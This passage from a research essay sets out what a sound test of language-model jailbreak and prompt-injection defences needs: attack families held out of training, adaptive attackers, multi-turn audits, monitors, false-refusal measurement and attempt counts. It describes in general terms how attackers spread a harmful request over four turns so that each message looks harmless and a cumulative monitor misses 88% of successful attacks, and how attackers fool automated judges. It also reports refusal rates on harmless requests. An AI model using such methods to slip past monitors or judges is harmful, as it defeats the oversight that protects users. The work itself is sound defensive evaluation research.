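Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models. They acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks still got through several filters combined. The CASCADE results can help in choosing among filters for ordinary attackers, but they don't show that any combination would withstand an adaptive attacker.

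### What a sound test needs

A claim that a defence stops new attacks needs evidence from whole families of attacks that its developers kept out of training. The number of families matters more than the number of prompts. Suppose a defence blocks all six families in a test, with a thousand prompts from each. If those six were a random sample of the families attackers might use, up to 39% of all such families could still get through, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing more prompts from the same six would make the estimate for each family more precise but do little to narrow that range.

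The test also needs an attacker who knows how the defence works and can respond to it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the evolutionary search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with the details. The test should include human attackers too, because they found attacks that the search missed.

The August 2026 audit shows that testing with single messages isn't enough. Pratap and colleagues also ran 1,000 conversations on each model, with the attacker spreading a harmful request over four turns.

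| Model | Attack success, single message | Attack success, four turns |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 75.7% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 56.1% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 59.9% |

The two models that failed on single messages also did badly over four turns. But a perfect result on single messages predicted almost nothing about a model's four-turn result, which ranged from 5.0% to 75.7% among the four models with perfect single-message results.

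A monitor was running in all of the longer conversations. After each turn i, it updated a running total,

$$G_i=\max(0,\;G_{i-1}+\ell_i)$$

and raised an alarm if the total passed a threshold. The score ℓ<sub>i</sub> is positive when the turn looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary conversation. When each message looks harmless by itself, the scores stay near or below zero and the total never builds up. The monitor flagged only 12.1% of the successful attacks. Its original developers had reported a 93% success rate on another benchmark, but they hadn't specified how to add up the evidence, so the audit tested a rule of its own.

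The audit has no four-turn results without the monitor, so it can't show how much the monitor helped. A proper test needs that comparison. It should also let the attacker write each message in response to the model's last reply, because a fixed script can't adapt.

Researchers should measure false refusals on more than one kind of harmless request. Anthropic's latest system refused only 0.05% of real traffic, but Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. A biologist might therefore get far more refusals than the average user. XSTest has the opposite bias because all its questions are close to the boundary, so the 8% false refusal rate in the CASCADE results would probably be much lower in ordinary use. Tests of models that carry out tasks should also report how many ordinary tasks the models still complete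 with the defence in place. Gemini's result with PIGuard would look much better without that figure.

Researchers should also have people check a sample of the successes and failures. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers can fool the automated judges that score these tests, and verified all their own successful attacks by hand.

Finally, a success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. Luo and Han gave Vicuna, an early open chatbot, plain harmful requests with no attack technique. It complied with 58% of them within five tries per request and 98% within 80. The same increase in tries raised Llama 3's rate only from 16% to 27%, so no simple correction can make results from different numbers of attempts comparable. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting how success rises with the number of attempts, along with the time, computing power and feedback the attacker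 had.
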